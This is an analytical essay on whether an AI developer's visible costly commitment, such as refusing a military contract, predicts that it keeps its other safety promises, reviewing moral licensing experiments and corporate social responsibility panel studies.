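# Does a visible prosocial commitment predict that an AI developer will keep its other safety promises?

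## What does it mean for one commitment to predict another?

The companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, make public promises about how they will limit the harm those models could do. Most of these promises are voluntary, and outsiders can seldom look inside a company to check whether it keeps them. Outsiders can sometimes see a developer make a sacrifice, such as turning down a contract, delaying a model or setting aside resources for safety work. Many people take such a sacrifice as a sign that the company will keep its other promises too. This may be true of all such sacrifices, only some kinds, or none.

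The promises come in several forms. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight voluntary commitments that seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) accepted in July 2023. They agreed, among other things, to have insiders and outside experts test new models for dangerous behaviour, to invest in protecting unreleased model weights (the files of numbers that make up a trained model), and to publish reports on what each significant new model can and cannot do. Nine more companies signed over the following year. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, many of them the same ones, went further. Each agreed to publish a document explaining how it would manage severe risks and, in the extreme, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" (AGORA, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*,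 2024). Developers also make promises about particular uses, and several once barred military applications of their models. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a graded comparison of nine companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gradually reversed that position between 2024 and 2026.

### Safety promises and costly commitments

A *safety promise* is an AI developer's public statement of what it will or will not do to limit harm from its systems. One example is the White House pledge to publish a report on each significant new model.

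Many safety promises are now collected in a *safety framework*, a developer's published rules on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. The company usually names a worrying capability, such as real help in making a biological weapon, commits to testing its models for it, and states what it will do if a model comes close. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) describes the typical response as tighter security around the model's weights and stronger limits on how people can use the model. Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and eleven other companies have since followed. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) counted 61 separate commitments in one recent version of Anthropic's policy. A company's "other promises" may therefore include dozens of commitments, some easy to keep and some very expensive.

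A *costly commitment* is a public act or pledge that takes money, business or freedom of action from the company that makes it. For example, the Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model, citing concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and forfeited the contract.

A company that gives up money or business loses it at once, but one that gives up freedom of action by committing to a future course feels the loss only when the promise limits what it wants to do. Scholars of international relations call this kind of commitment "tying hands". *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which applies the idea to assurances between states, defines it as making a later reversal more damaging. The best-known case in AI was Anthropic's pause commitment, a promise to stop developing or releasing models if the required safeguards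 were not ready. It was both a safety promise and a commitment that could require a sacrifice. Anthropic dropped it on 24 February 2026.

That episode also led people to reason from one commitment to another. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that some observers lost trust in the company's commitments because of the change, and accept that one might now be less confident about the new ones. Someone who admires the Pentagon refusal, and so trusts the company's other promises more, is reasoning the same way. Each inference starts from one visible act by the same company, and they can't both be right about the remaining promises.

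Anthropic had already set limits on the use of its models for autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, so the refusal is direct evidence that it meant those limits. It is much less clearly evidence that Anthropic will keep its promises about testing, security or reporting, which are the ones at issue when asking whether one commitment predicts another.

### What firms do for society, and to it

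Most of the research on whether organizations that do good deeds also behave well concerns ordinary firms. *Corporate social responsibility* (CSR) is what a firm does for society beyond what the law requires, such as paying for local housing projects. *Corporate social irresponsibility* (CSI) is conduct that harms others or shifts the firm's costs onto them, such as moving production to a country with weak labour standards to save money. *Corporate Social Responsibility for Irresponsibility* (Kotchen and Moon, 2011) builds on the economist Geoffrey Heal and defines both in economic terms. CSR reduces the costs a firm imposes on outsiders or prevents conflict over who gains and who loses, and CSI does the reverse.

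Kotchen and Moon keep a firm's good marks separate from its bad ones, following earlier work by Mattingly and Berman, which found that the two measure different things. A firm can have plenty of both. A good deal of research instead subtracts the bad marks from the good ones to get a single score. In that score every good deed cancels some misconduct, so nobody can use it to test whether the two go together in practice.

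### Three ways to connect a good deed with later conduct

If developers who had made a commitment that required sacrifice went on to keep more of their other promises than developers who had not, or fewer, quite different processes could explain the pattern.

The deed may itself change what the company does afterwards. A developer that has refused a contract on principle may attract employees who care about principle and journalists who watch it for inconsistency, which makes it harder to back out of other promises. The deed could equally make the company less likely to keep those promises. Psychologists use the term moral licensing for the tendency to behave worse after a good deed because the deed seems to permit it.

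A visible commitment may also predict others because it reveals what the company was already like. Managers who worry about harm will turn down some business and will also test their models carefully, though neither habit causes the other. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that companies that signed the pledges in July 2023 later scored 69% on average for fulfilling them, against 44.6% for those that signed that September. Existing differences between the companies probably explain this gap. A two-month head start is unlikely to have mattered much, since both groups had more than fifteen months before the scoring. Wang, Huang and colleagues guess that the early signers' business practices fitted the pledges better, in which case signing early would have done little to change those companies.

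The remaining possibility is that a company's good deed may be a response to its earlier misconduct. Kotchen and Moon looked for this in nearly 3,000 listed US companies between 1991 and 2005, using the KLD ratings, which list each firm's social strengths and concerns separately every year. When they compared each company only with itself over time, an increase of one standard deviation (a common measure of how widely firms differ) in concerns went with an increase of about 0.1 standard deviations in strengths the next year. The figure was 0.19 when they also counted differences between companies, which suggests that the overall pattern partly reflects lasting traits of firms and partly reflects what happened to them.

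I would not call a tenth of a standard deviation a large effect, and the comparison over time cannot rule out a third factor, such as a surge of press attention, that adds to both lists. The result for corporate governance is still closely relevant to AI developers. Firms with bad marks for governance showed little extra effort on governance but earned more good marks in most other areas. Their good deeds were real, but someone who saw only those would not have known about the governance problems.

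### Prediction and advice

An outsider who only wants a forecast does not need to know which of these processes is at work. A customer choosing a supplier, or an engineer choosing an employer, only needs to know that companies taking a certain kind of action usually keep a certain kind of promise. If early signers of a pledge tend to fulfil it, early signing helps predict whether a company will keep the pledge.

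Advice to companies requires more than evidence that signing predicts good conduct, because telling a developer to make a visible sacrifice so that it becomes more trustworthy assumes that the sacrifice changes its later conduct. If early signers scored well because their practices were already good, a careless company that rushed to sign would remain careless. Advice to governments also requires more, because if a rule made every developer sign on the first day, there would be no difference between early and late signers, and observers could learn nothing from the signing date.

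Causes still matter to forecasters because they determine when the association will fail. A gesture that reveals a company's character stops being informative once the owners or managers change, or once companies start making such gestures to win trust. Sometimes there is no association to begin with. Kotchen and Moon cite an assessment of the KLD ratings by Chatterji, Levine and Toffel, who compared the environmental ratings with pollution records and regulatory compliance. The list of concerns summarised a firm's past performance well, but the list of strengths had no predictive value.

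### Base rates and likelihood ratios

How much a gesture should change a forecast depends on the base rate and the likelihood ratio. The *base rate* is how often companies keep promises of a given kind, before we know anything about the particular company. The *likelihood ratio* is how much more often the gesture appears among companies that will keep the promise than among those that will break it.

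Imagine 100 companies, half of which keep their promises. Suppose 40% of the promise-keepers and 20% of the promise-breakers make a costly gesture at some point.

| | Made the gesture | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep their promises | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Break their promises | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

In a hypothetical group of 100 companies, 50 keep their safety promises. Of those 50, 40% make the gesture, compared with 20% of the other 50, so the likelihood ratio is 40 divided by 20, or 2. Thirty companies make the gesture and 20 of them keep their promises, so an observer who sees the gesture should raise the estimate from 50% to 67%. In general, the odds after the evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. Here, odds of 1 to 1 become 2 to 1, which is 67%. The absence of a gesture is weak evidence that a company will break its promises,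 since only 30 of the 70 companies without one, or 43%, keep theirs.

The forecast depends as much on how many companies keep their promises overall as on the gesture. If only 20 of the 100 companies kept their promises, the same gesture would raise the estimate from 20% to 33%, and the observer should still expect a broken promise. A gesture is not stronger evidence just because it is rare. If 4% of keepers and 2% of breakers make it, the ratio is still 2. If both groups make the gesture equally often, the ratio is 1 and the forecast should not change. If companies with something to make up for are more likely to make the gesture, the ratio falls below 1 and the gesture should lower the forecast.

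The base rate for AI developers is hard to pin down, and it varies with the promise. Twenty companies eventually signed the Seoul commitments, and *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counted eight that had not published the framework they had promised, so 60% kept that promise. The average score on the White House pledges was just over half, but Wang and colleagues gave no credit where they found no public evidence, so a company that complied quietly scored the same as one that did nothing. The base rate also depends on what counts as keeping a promise. A developer that withdraws a pledge before it would have to act on it has not broken the pledge in the narrow sense, though anyone who had relied on it would probably disagree. A tally that leaves out such cases will give a higher base rate than one that counts them as broken.

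### The missing study

No published study appears to have tested directly whether a costly commitment by an AI developer predicts how well it keeps its other safety promises. Such a test would need a dated list of costly commitments, a list of unrelated promises that came due afterwards, and the outcomes for developers with and without such a commitment. Existing work covers parts of this. Wang and colleagues scored how well developers had fulfilled one set of pledges at a single point in time. Zhu compared successive versions of safety frameworks to see how many of the changes the developers had disclosed, but did not look at what else they had given up. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026), which examines whether AI companies gradually get used to cutting corners, leaves for future work a study comparing the direction of change in these documents with competitive events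 and safety incidents. That study would not cover costly commitments either.

The question is hard to answer partly because there are so few developers to compare. Twelve have published frameworks, and Zhu found only seven with two or more labelled versions to compare. With so few, one company's change of course could reverse the result. An answer therefore has to draw on related evidence. Studies of ordinary firms have larger samples, but few of those firms ever promised to stop making their main product if it became too dangerous. Psychology experiments can isolate causes, but they study individual people rather than companies. The theory of costly signals describes the conditions under which a sacrifice should be informative, but not whether a given company meets them. Only the developers' own record concerns the relevant companies and promises, and it covers a handful of firms over little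 more than three years.

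## Why might a good deed be followed by worse conduct, or by better?

Psychologists have studied how a good deed affects later conduct mostly in individuals, and mostly with one experimental design. They give some participants a chance to do something good and the others a neutral task, then put everyone in a situation where behaving badly is tempting. If the people who did the good deed behave worse than the rest, researchers call it *moral licensing*, and if they behave better, *moral consistency*. Participants are assigned to the groups at random, so a difference between the groups should come from the deed and not from the character of the people who did it. These experiments therefore can't show whether people who choose to do a good deed were more trustworthy to begin with.

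### Credits and credentials

In the *moral credits* explanation of licensing, good deeds are like deposits in a bank account and bad deeds are like withdrawals. *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect* (Rotella, Jung and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who volunteers all day and then litters. Under this explanation, the volunteer knows that littering is wrong but isn't much troubled by it, because the day's balance is still positive.

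On the *moral credentials* account, the good deed changes how the later act looks. For example, a manager hires a woman for one post and then prefers a man for the next. The preference might come from prejudice or from an honest judgement about the job, but the earlier choice seems to rule out prejudice. The manager therefore doesn't see the later preference as a wrong that the earlier hire has to offset.

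These accounts predict different behaviour. Credits can excuse an open wrong such as theft, since the thief doesn't have to deny that it is wrong, but credentials only help with an act that could be seen as innocent. People also use up credits, whereas a record of fair hiring should be as good a defence the tenth time as the first. Credits should be usable in any field, but credentials should work best in the field where someone earned them, because fair hiring is poor evidence of honesty about tax.

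Suppose a developer refuses a weapons contract on principle and later releases a model without finishing the tests it promised. On the credits account, its leaders might admit to themselves that they broke the promise but feel that the refusal had earned them some leeway. On the credentials account, it would have to be debatable whether they broke the promise at all, for example because it was unclear whether an upgraded model was different enough from the last one to need fresh tests. Having refused the contract, they could choose the convenient answer and still believe they were being honest. Safety promises leave a lot of room for such judgments. The White House pledge to publish reports, for example, covers each significant new model, and a company has to judge which models are significant.

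### The founding experiment

*Moral Credentials and the Expression of Prejudice* (Monin and Miller, 2001) began this line of research with three experiments on Princeton undergraduates. In one, a group of students judged five statements about women, such as that most women are not really smart. Another group judged milder versions about "some women", which are harder to reject, and a comparison group saw no statements. All the students then imagined running a cement company that needed someone to negotiate with builders, and said whether a man or a woman would suit the job better.

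Students who saw the cruder list rejected about four of the five statements, against two and a half for the milder list, so they had more reason to think they weren't sexist. On a seven-point scale, where 4 meant no preference and higher numbers favoured a man, they averaged 4.8, compared with 4.3 for students who saw the milder list and 4.5 for those who saw no statements. The effect appeared only among men. Monin and Miller suspected that the crude statements had insulted the women who read them, and some of these women did complain.

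The next experiment therefore used a different good deed. 132 students picked one of five applicants for a consulting job. The best applicant, who had the highest grades and a degree from a prestigious university, was a white woman or a Black man for some students and a white man for the others. The other four were always white men. Students then considered either the cement job or a post in a small-town police force whose officers were hostile to Black colleagues. The average preference for a man or a white officer was 4.8 among students who had been able to choose a woman or a Black man, and 4.4 among the rest. This time men and women responded alike.

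Choosing the best applicant was almost no evidence of virtue, since rejecting her would have been self-defeating. Yet Monin and Miller remark that people treated "at most a molehill's worth of goodwill" as proof of great virtue. They compare this to tokenism, where an employer advertises the few minority staff it has promoted as though this proved it was fair.

Monin and Miller tested whether students worried about how they looked to the researcher or to themselves. A different experimenter handed out the police question, so students believed nobody would connect their two answers. The average was 4.8, almost the same as the 4.9 when one experimenter collected both, and well above the 4.2 of the students without credentials. This suggests that students were concerned with their self-image, though only 30 took part across the three groups.

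Monin and Miller thought a good record makes people less afraid to act on a wish to discriminate that they already have, rather than creating that wish. If so, a good deed should matter most where temptation is already strong. A developer in a close race to release a model has a motive to cut its testing short. An earlier sacrifice might make that easier, but it would not have this effect on a developer without such a motive.

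### Cleansing and consistency

If people keep a balance of moral credits, they should also try to restore it when it goes negative. Psychologists call this *moral cleansing*. In one experiment by Sachdeva and colleagues, which Kuper and Bott (2019) describe in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*, people wrote a story about themselves using either unflattering words such as "greedy" and "disloyal" or neutral words such as "book". Those who used the unflattering words said they would give more to charity. In an older experiment that Monin and Miller cite, researchers gave some students false readings suggesting that they were prejudiced. Outside the laboratory, these students then gave more money to a Black panhandler than students without such readings.

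In cleansing, the good deed follows bad conduct, so someone who sees only the good deed has some evidence of earlier misconduct. This fits what Kotchen and Moon found in listed companies, where more bad marks in one year went with slightly more good marks in the next.

The case for moral consistency rests on the idea that people learn what they are like by watching what they do. Someone who has turned down a bribe may conclude that they are honest, and then act honestly to match. Salespeople have long used a version of this by asking for a small favour before a large one. By this reasoning, a developer's leaders who had refused one contract would come to see themselves as people who refuse such things.

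Psychologists can use either licensing or consistency to explain any result after seeing it, so the theories are useful only if someone can predict which effect will occur. Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Moral Licensing*, list several proposals. Recent, concrete acts are supposed to lead to licensing, and more distant or abstract memories of good conduct to consistency. People who see a good deed as progress towards a goal are supposed to slack off, while those who see it as an expression of commitment keep going. Another proposal concerns how much the person gave up to do the deed. Donnelly and colleagues add that researchers still don't understand well when each effect occurs.

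### How much licensing survives replication

By 2015, moral licensing seemed to be an established effect. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Moral Licensing* (Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg, 2015) combined 91 studies with 7,397 participants and estimated its size at d = 0.31, meaning that the average behavior of people who had done a good deed was 0.31 standard deviations worse than that of people who had not. At that size, about 62% of the people who had done a good deed would behave worse than the average person who had not. The review also found larger effects in published studies than in unpublished ones, so the average may be too high. If journals prefer striking results, studies that found no effect go unpublished, and an average of the rest overstates the effect.

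Kuper and Bott tried to estimate how much missing studies had inflated the average licensing effect. They started from a later, larger collection of studies and corrected mistakes in it, including one effect that should have been about 0.5 but appeared twice, as 3.2 and as 3.5. That left 76 independent results with an average of 0.27. They then applied two corrections for missing studies. The first relies on the fact that small studies are imprecise, so those with modest effects rarely reach statistical significance and rarely get published. If the small studies in a collection show much bigger effects than the large ones, a line fitted through the results can be used to estimate what a perfectly precise study would find. This gave -0.05, which means no licensing. The second correction estimates how much less likely a non-significant result is to be published and adjusts the average accordingly,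 which gave 0.18.

Kuper and Bott suspect that even the estimate of 0.18 is too high, because it fell to about 0.05 or lower when they assumed that journals also favour results just short of significance. If 0.18 is right, and half of all people would break a certain promise without having done a good deed first, then a good deed would raise that share to about 57%. That change would hardly help anyone forecast a single person's conduct.

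New experiments have mostly agreed with the low estimates. A large project that repeated Monin and Miller's work with 3,134 participants found an effect of 0.15. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Licensing via Credentials*, repeated the hiring experiment with 932 Americans and published their plan in advance. Hiring a Black applicant had almost no influence on later preferences about ethnicity (d between 0.02 and 0.08). Hiring a woman made people less inclined to prefer a man afterwards (d between -0.50 and -0.38), which looks like consistency. Xiao and colleagues also found no sign that it mattered whether people had earned their credentials in the same field or a different one. Because there was little licensing overall, this is weak evidence on whether credentials earned in one field affect behavior in another.

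Donnelly and colleagues drew studies at random from the published literature to avoid unintentionally choosing easy or famous targets. They registered their methods in advance, then repeated each study online with two and a half times the original number of participants. Of the 25 findings they tested, 73% had originally shown licensing. In the new experiments only two (8%) did, one of them only marginally significant. Five (20%) showed consistency, and the other 72% showed no clear effect. With 25 tests, luck alone would produce a significant result in a particular direction less than once on average, so the five cases of consistency are hard to dismiss. All five came from studies of charitable giving or environmental behaviour.

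Rotella and colleagues suggest a different explanation for these failures, which is that licensing depends on having an audience. Online participants lack one, and *Failure to replicate moral licensing and moral cleansing in an online experiment* (Rotella and Barclay, 2020) found neither effect. Once other people think well of someone, that person can behave slightly worse without losing their good opinion. Rotella and colleagues tested this on 115 experiments with 21,770 participants, sorting the experiments by whether anyone could see what participants did. After correcting for missing studies, they estimated an effect of 0.51 where others were watching and -0.01 where nobody was.

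An effect of 0.51 would be considerable, but Rotella and colleagues could not establish whether anyone was watching in 35 of the studies. The other studies were not randomly assigned to have an audience, so the watched experiments may have differed from the unwatched ones in other ways. Monin and Miller's experiment with a second experimenter is also evidence against the finding, though it had very few participants. If Rotella and colleagues are right, the finding is still a concern for AI developers, whose public conduct has a large and attentive audience. Developers would be most likely to rely on a good reputation to excuse lapses that outsiders could see and forgive. They would not need that reputation to get away with skipping an internal test, because outsiders would not see it.

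If a good deed licenses worse conduct by serving as a credential, the effect should be strongest when the later act is ambiguous. To test this in the same analysis, Rotella and colleagues had assistants rate how clearly each act reflected on a person's character. Licensing was no stronger for the ambiguous acts than for the clear ones. This counts against credentials as a general explanation, though it doesn't show that people balance bad deeds against good ones.

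Researchers still disagree about how a good deed affects later conduct. Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024), in *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior*, examined both consistency and switching between good and bad conduct. According to Rotella and colleagues, the 2024 results put the licensing effect at only 0.11. In March 2026, Feess, Sarel and Schilling still described the evidence on moral balancing as mixed in *Moral Accounting and Real Effort*. An average effect of zero could hide licensing in some settings and consistency in others, so the proposed conditions matter more than the average.

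### Costly deeds and cheap ones

Most of these experiments used good deeds that required almost no sacrifice, such as recalling a kind act or picking the obviously best candidate, whereas refusing a contract or delaying a product is expensive. In *Paying to Be Nice*, Gneezy, Imas and colleagues (2012) compared costly and costless deeds in the laboratory and in a large field experiment.

*Paying to Be Nice* argues that people learn about themselves from what they give up. Someone who makes a sacrifice to do good comes to see themselves as that sort of person and goes on to act like it. Someone whose good deed required no sacrifice learns very little from it, so their later conduct is less likely to match and may even get worse. Both of the paper's experiments supported this account. On this evidence, a developer's large sacrifice should make its leaders more likely to behave well afterwards,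 while a gesture that required little sacrifice might make them feel entitled to lapse.

This is the most encouraging result in the psychological literature for anyone inclined to trust a developer that has given something up, but it rests on two experiments. Leif Nelson, who worked on both, later helped lead the random audit with Donnelly, which lists the size of the sacrifice among several conditions whose effects are unsettled. The audit also found consistency more often than licensing, although most of its good deeds required little sacrifice, so a large sacrifice does not seem necessary for people to stay consistent. The sacrifices in experiments are also small enough for one person to make alone. Whether outsiders can learn something from how much a developer gives up is a separate question.

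The argument also depends on who bears the loss. When a developer gives up a contract, a founder with a large shareholding loses something personally. An engineer on a salary may lose nothing, and investors who had no say in the decision may lose most of all. If people learn from sacrifices that they choose and bear themselves, a founder should learn more from the company's sacrifice than its staff do. Feess and colleagues point to a similar difference between experiments, some of which let people make the moral choice themselves while others assign them to a moral or immoral outcome. Most employees are like the participants who are assigned an outcome.

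### From a person to a firm

A company has no self-image, so these effects can affect its conduct only through the people who work there. Someone has to feel that the good deed entitles them to behave worse or obliges them to behave better, and then influence a later decision.

The simplest case is a chief executive who makes both decisions, and who might refuse a military contract in March and decide in June whether a model is ready to release. Executives can also take personal credit for what the company does, in interviews and in their own minds, which licensing requires. In a sample of 49 large US firms, good works tended to precede misconduct. That fits this explanation, though company records can't show what the executives were thinking.

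Sometimes people do a good deed because they already plan to do something doubtful. In *The strategic pursuit of moral credentials* (Merritt, Effron and colleagues, 2012), participants who were told to expect a situation in which they might appear racist, such as having to turn down a Black job applicant, made more effort beforehand to show that they weren't. A company's leaders might likewise announce something admirable because they intend to drop an awkward promise a few months later. The announcement would not cause the retreat, but it would still be a warning sign for the promise. This worry applies less to giving up a large contract, which would be an expensive way to get such cover, than to announcements that cost the company little.

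Employees could also feel licensed to behave worse by their employer's good deeds. In *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, List and Momeni tested this by hiring people for real online jobs and telling some of them that the company gave money to UNICEF's education programmes. In the published version, which covers more than 1,500 workers, 24% more of them shirked their main duties when the company had a social programme. An earlier draft, with more than 3,000 workers, put the increase at 20%. The quality of the work did not change significantly. According to Chicago Booth, the proposed mechanism is that workers felt better about themselves because their work helped a charity, and so felt freer to cheat.

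Burbano and Chiles (2018), in *Corporate Social Responsibility and Employee Misconduct*, ran a similar experiment and got the opposite result. They paid online workers to make market research calls and report which ones they had completed. The workers didn't know that the researchers owned the phone numbers and could check every report. Out of five calls, workers who had read about their employer's good works falsely reported 0.65 fewer on average, and workers who signed an honour code falsely reported 0.54 fewer. Neither measure reduced false claims for bonus payments. In a separate survey of about 200 full-time employees, people felt worse about lying to an employer who did good, but did not feel that they were doing good themselves.

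The wording of the message may explain the disagreement. According to Burbano and Chiles, the draft by List and Momeni showed a significant effect only when the message said that the company was donating "on behalf of all workers who help us with this project". People may feel licensed by a good deed only when they can count it as partly their own. An engineer who joined a developer because of its stand on safety might count its refusal of a contract that way. A colleague who only admires the company for the refusal would be more like the workers in Burbano and Chiles's study, who became more honest about their calls.

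Both experiments used temporary workers doing small jobs, and most of the misconduct hurt the employer rather than the public. The results are still relevant to safety promises, because ordinary shirking can also harm the public. An engineer who reports a safety test as complete when it isn't cheats the employer and also breaks the company's promise.

A good record can also make other people less willing to object. *Moral Observer-Licensing in Cyberspace* describes research finding that people condemn a hit-and-run less severely if they know the driver has helped the homeless, and that subordinates tolerate more abuse from supervisors who have behaved well before. If the same holds inside an AI developer, staff might accept a release decision they would have challenged under a leader with a worse record. This could happen even if the leader does not feel licensed by past good deeds.

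Most decisions in a large company involve many people, so effects seen in individuals may not carry over directly to a firm. The executives who refuse a contract may never see the test results for the next model, and the team that runs the tests may have had no part in the refusal. A person who feels entitled to cut a corner may have to deal with a colleague who doesn't. But when responsibility for a promise is spread among enough people, someone can drop it without feeling that they need a past good deed to excuse it.

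There is some evidence that people can borrow moral credit from others. Donnelly and colleagues mention an experiment in which having a close friend select a minority candidate was enough to produce licensing. But Kuper and Bott removed four studies of borrowed credentials from their analysis because the studies did not test licensing in the traditional sense, and Rotella and colleagues excluded such studies too. Their estimates therefore cover only people who did the good deed themselves, which most of a developer's staff have not done when its leaders turn down a contract.

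## Do firms behave better or worse after investing in social responsibility?

Experiments on individuals can't show what a company does after its leaders have done something admirable, so management researchers study companies directly. They take yearly ratings of hundreds or thousands of firms and check whether good marks tend to come before or after bad ones. With this kind of data, called a *panel*, researchers can see the order of events and compare each firm with its own past. That comparison removes the influence of anything about the firm that never changes, but not the influence of changes such as a new chief executive.

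### Good deeds that come first

In *License to Ill* (2013), Margaret Ormiston and Elaine Wong apply moral licensing to whole firms. They reasoned that corporate social responsibility (CSR) earns a company's leaders moral credits, and that the leaders then feel free to treat employees, customers or neighbours less well. In their data, firms that did more CSR later behaved more irresponsibly, and the link was stronger under chief executives who made a public show of being moral. Sean Nealon, writing for Wong's university, puts the rate at roughly one harmful act for every five good ones.

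Nealon's example is BP. In 2008 its chief executive, Tony Hayward, said that its safety record was among the best in the industry, and the company ran safety training for its staff. In 2010 managers missed warning signs on the Deepwater Horizon rig, and an explosion killed 11 people. The case shows only that a safety claim can come before a disaster, since a company with no safety training might have had the same accident.

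The study's main weakness is its sample. Ormiston and Wong started with the 2002 Fortune 500 and kept only firms whose chief executive had been the subject of at least ten press articles of about 1,000 words. That left 49 firms, including IBM, Nike and Pepsi, and a sample that small can easily produce a chance result. Selecting firms by press coverage is also a problem because rating agencies rely partly on media reports. Reporters who follow a company closely will write about both its charity and its scandals, so a famous firm can get good and bad ratings without one leading to the other.

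If the pattern is real, though, AI developers are more likely than most firms to show it. Journalists write at length about the heads of the leading developers, and several of these executives often speak about the ethics of what they build. They look more like the 49 chief executives than like the head of an average listed company.

Good deeds can also appear to come before misconduct for a reason unrelated to licensing. *The dark side of CSR*, a study of regulatory penalties, cites work by Ferrés and Marcet on companies that had fixed prices. These companies increased their good works around the time of the antitrust investigation, apparently because they expected the scandal to come out. The price-fixing had happened earlier, but someone relying on public records would have seen the good works first. Outsiders watching an AI developer face the same difficulty, since the company knows about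 a skipped or failed safety test long before anyone else does.

### Good deeds that follow harm

Kotchen and Moon found the opposite order, in which bad marks came first and the small rise in good marks mentioned earlier (about 0.10) followed a year later. Their panel has 11,041 yearly observations of 2,914 firms. Good deeds meant to make up for earlier misconduct are known as the *penance effect*.

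Ratings don't show managers' motives, so the evidence that firms are making amends is indirect. If they are making amends to the public, the effect should be larger in industries that get more public attention. Kotchen and Moon analyzed 14 industries separately and found larger effects in car and aircraft manufacturing (0.18), chemicals and drugs (0.15) and banking (0.13), but no clear effect in paper and publishing, food and clothing, or transport. They interpret this as support, though they acknowledge that no one can say definitively which industries are most in the public eye.

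The pattern has exceptions. Kotchen and Moon name "big oil" as an industry that people associate with harm, yet mining and refining showed no effect. The refining estimate is very rough, because that group had only 45 firms. Software companies fall into a group labelled hotels and entertainment, which covers industry codes 7000 to 7999. The estimate for that group was 0.18, with a wide margin of error.

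Hurricane Katrina, which struck the United States in 2005, offers better evidence of motive because no firm caused it. Kotchen and Moon cite research by Muller and Kräussl, who found that companies with poor social reputations had worse stock returns after the storm and were more likely to donate to the relief effort. The donations helped the people who received them, but they were slight evidence of worse character in the donor.

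Kotchen and Moon then asked whether firms make amends in the area where they did the harm. Firms usually did so for the environment, where a rise of one standard deviation in concerns preceded a rise of 0.12 in strengths. The effects for human rights and community relations were similar but smaller.

Corporate governance was different. KLD's governance concerns include very high executive pay and poor accountability for political activity. When governance concerns increased, strengths rose by about 0.06 in diversity, 0.05 in community relations and 0.04 in both employee relations and the environment, but not in governance itself. Kotchen and Moon suggest that the people responsible for governance, who also decide on good works, preferred to do good elsewhere rather than reform themselves. Whether an AI developer keeps a safety promise often depends on governance too, because someone must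 have the authority to stop a release. A company could be generous in several visible ways while nobody inside it had that authority.

These results are limited in two ways. KLD covered about 650 companies until 2000 and about 3,100 from 2003, so most firms in the panel have at most three years of ratings, which is a short time in which to see a firm respond to its own misconduct. Kotchen and Moon also found almost the same results when they compared CSI with CSR in the same year instead of the next. They take this as a sign that the direction of causation is not a serious concern, but it could also mean that yearly ratings are too coarse to establish which came first.

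### Four explanations in one test

Penance is only one possible link between a firm's good deeds, its misconduct and its profits, and researchers who test one link at a time may mistake one for another. If rich firms do more of everything, for example, firms that do more good will also tend to do more harm, even if none of them wants to make amends. Charles Kang, Frank Germann and Rajdeep Grewal therefore tested four mechanisms together, in a study described by Gilroy (2016) in *Corporate social responsibility*.

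Under the *slack resources* mechanism, a firm does good because it has money to spare. Under *good management*, doing good improves the firm's finances. Under *penance*, the firm does good in response to its own earlier irresponsible behavior. Under *insurance*, it does good to build goodwill that will protect it if it later does harm.

Kang, Germann and Grewal studied more than 4,500 firms for up to 19 years. They used a vector autoregression, a set of equations that predicts the present values of CSR, CSI and financial performance from the past values of all three. This let them test whether misconduct still precedes good works after accounting for the firm's past profitability and good works.

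The test supported the penance explanation. It also supported good management, since firms that invested in CSR tended to benefit financially. It did not support slack resources or insurance. The insurance result is relevant to licensing, because in both explanations the good deeds come before the bad ones.

The good works did not repair the financial damage from the misconduct. This makes them harder to explain as a shrewd calculation, although managers may overestimate their benefits. Germann says that the correlation between corporate social responsibility and corporate social irresponsibility has risen sharply since the early 2000s. The three researchers think that some firms do good to offset earlier harm, while others do it as part of how they normally operate. An observer can't tell which motive a firm has from the good deed alone.

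An outsider can often see a firm's earlier record too, which turns out to be useful. *Understanding the dynamic relationships between CSR and CSIR* (Shao, Murrell and colleagues, 2021) used KLD ratings of 1,820 firms from 1991 to 2013 to test how responsible and irresponsible conduct were each related to later conduct of both kinds. The sample had 14,420 firm-years, or about eight years per firm, twice as many as Kotchen and Moon had.

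Their method, the Arellano–Bond estimator, accounts for how heavily a firm's rating this year depends on its rating last year. It analyzes year-to-year changes and uses older ratings to predict them, to keep chance variation in one year's rating from affecting both sides of the comparison. It works less well when ratings barely move, because older ratings then predict recent changes poorly.

Firms that had done harm later did more good, as in the earlier studies, but also more harm. Firms that had done good later did more good and less harm. This last result contradicts Ormiston and Wong, and a panel of 1,820 firms deserves more weight than one of 49 as evidence about the average large firm. The larger panel doesn't rule out licensing among companies with famous chief executives, which would be a small minority of its firms.

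For a forecaster, the fact that harmful firms tend to keep doing harm matters as much as the good news about CSR. Firms with clean records and firms with bad ones perform the same generous acts, but those with bad records are likely to do more harm. A forecast based on the act alone will be too optimistic about some of the most visibly generous firms.

### What a good mark measures

All of these results depend on whether the ratings reflect what firms actually do. KLD's analysts judged each company on about 80 yes-or-no items, using public records, media reports, the company's advertising, surveys and site visits. Chatterji, Levine and Toffel (2009), in *How Well do Social Ratings Actually Measure Corporate Social Responsibility?*, found that KLD's environmental strengths did not help predict firms' later environmental performance. But firms with more environmental concerns went on to pollute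 slightly more and break environmental rules slightly more often. They also found that KLD was not making the best use of public information.

One possible explanation is that polluters earn good marks by making amends. Kotchen and Moon found that the tendency for bad marks to lead to good marks of the same kind was strongest for the environment. If clean firms earn good marks in the ordinary course of business while polluters earn them as penance, a good mark would do little to distinguish the two groups, and its likelihood ratio would be close to 1. A simpler possibility is that analysts gave companies credit for advertised programmes that had little effect on how much they polluted.

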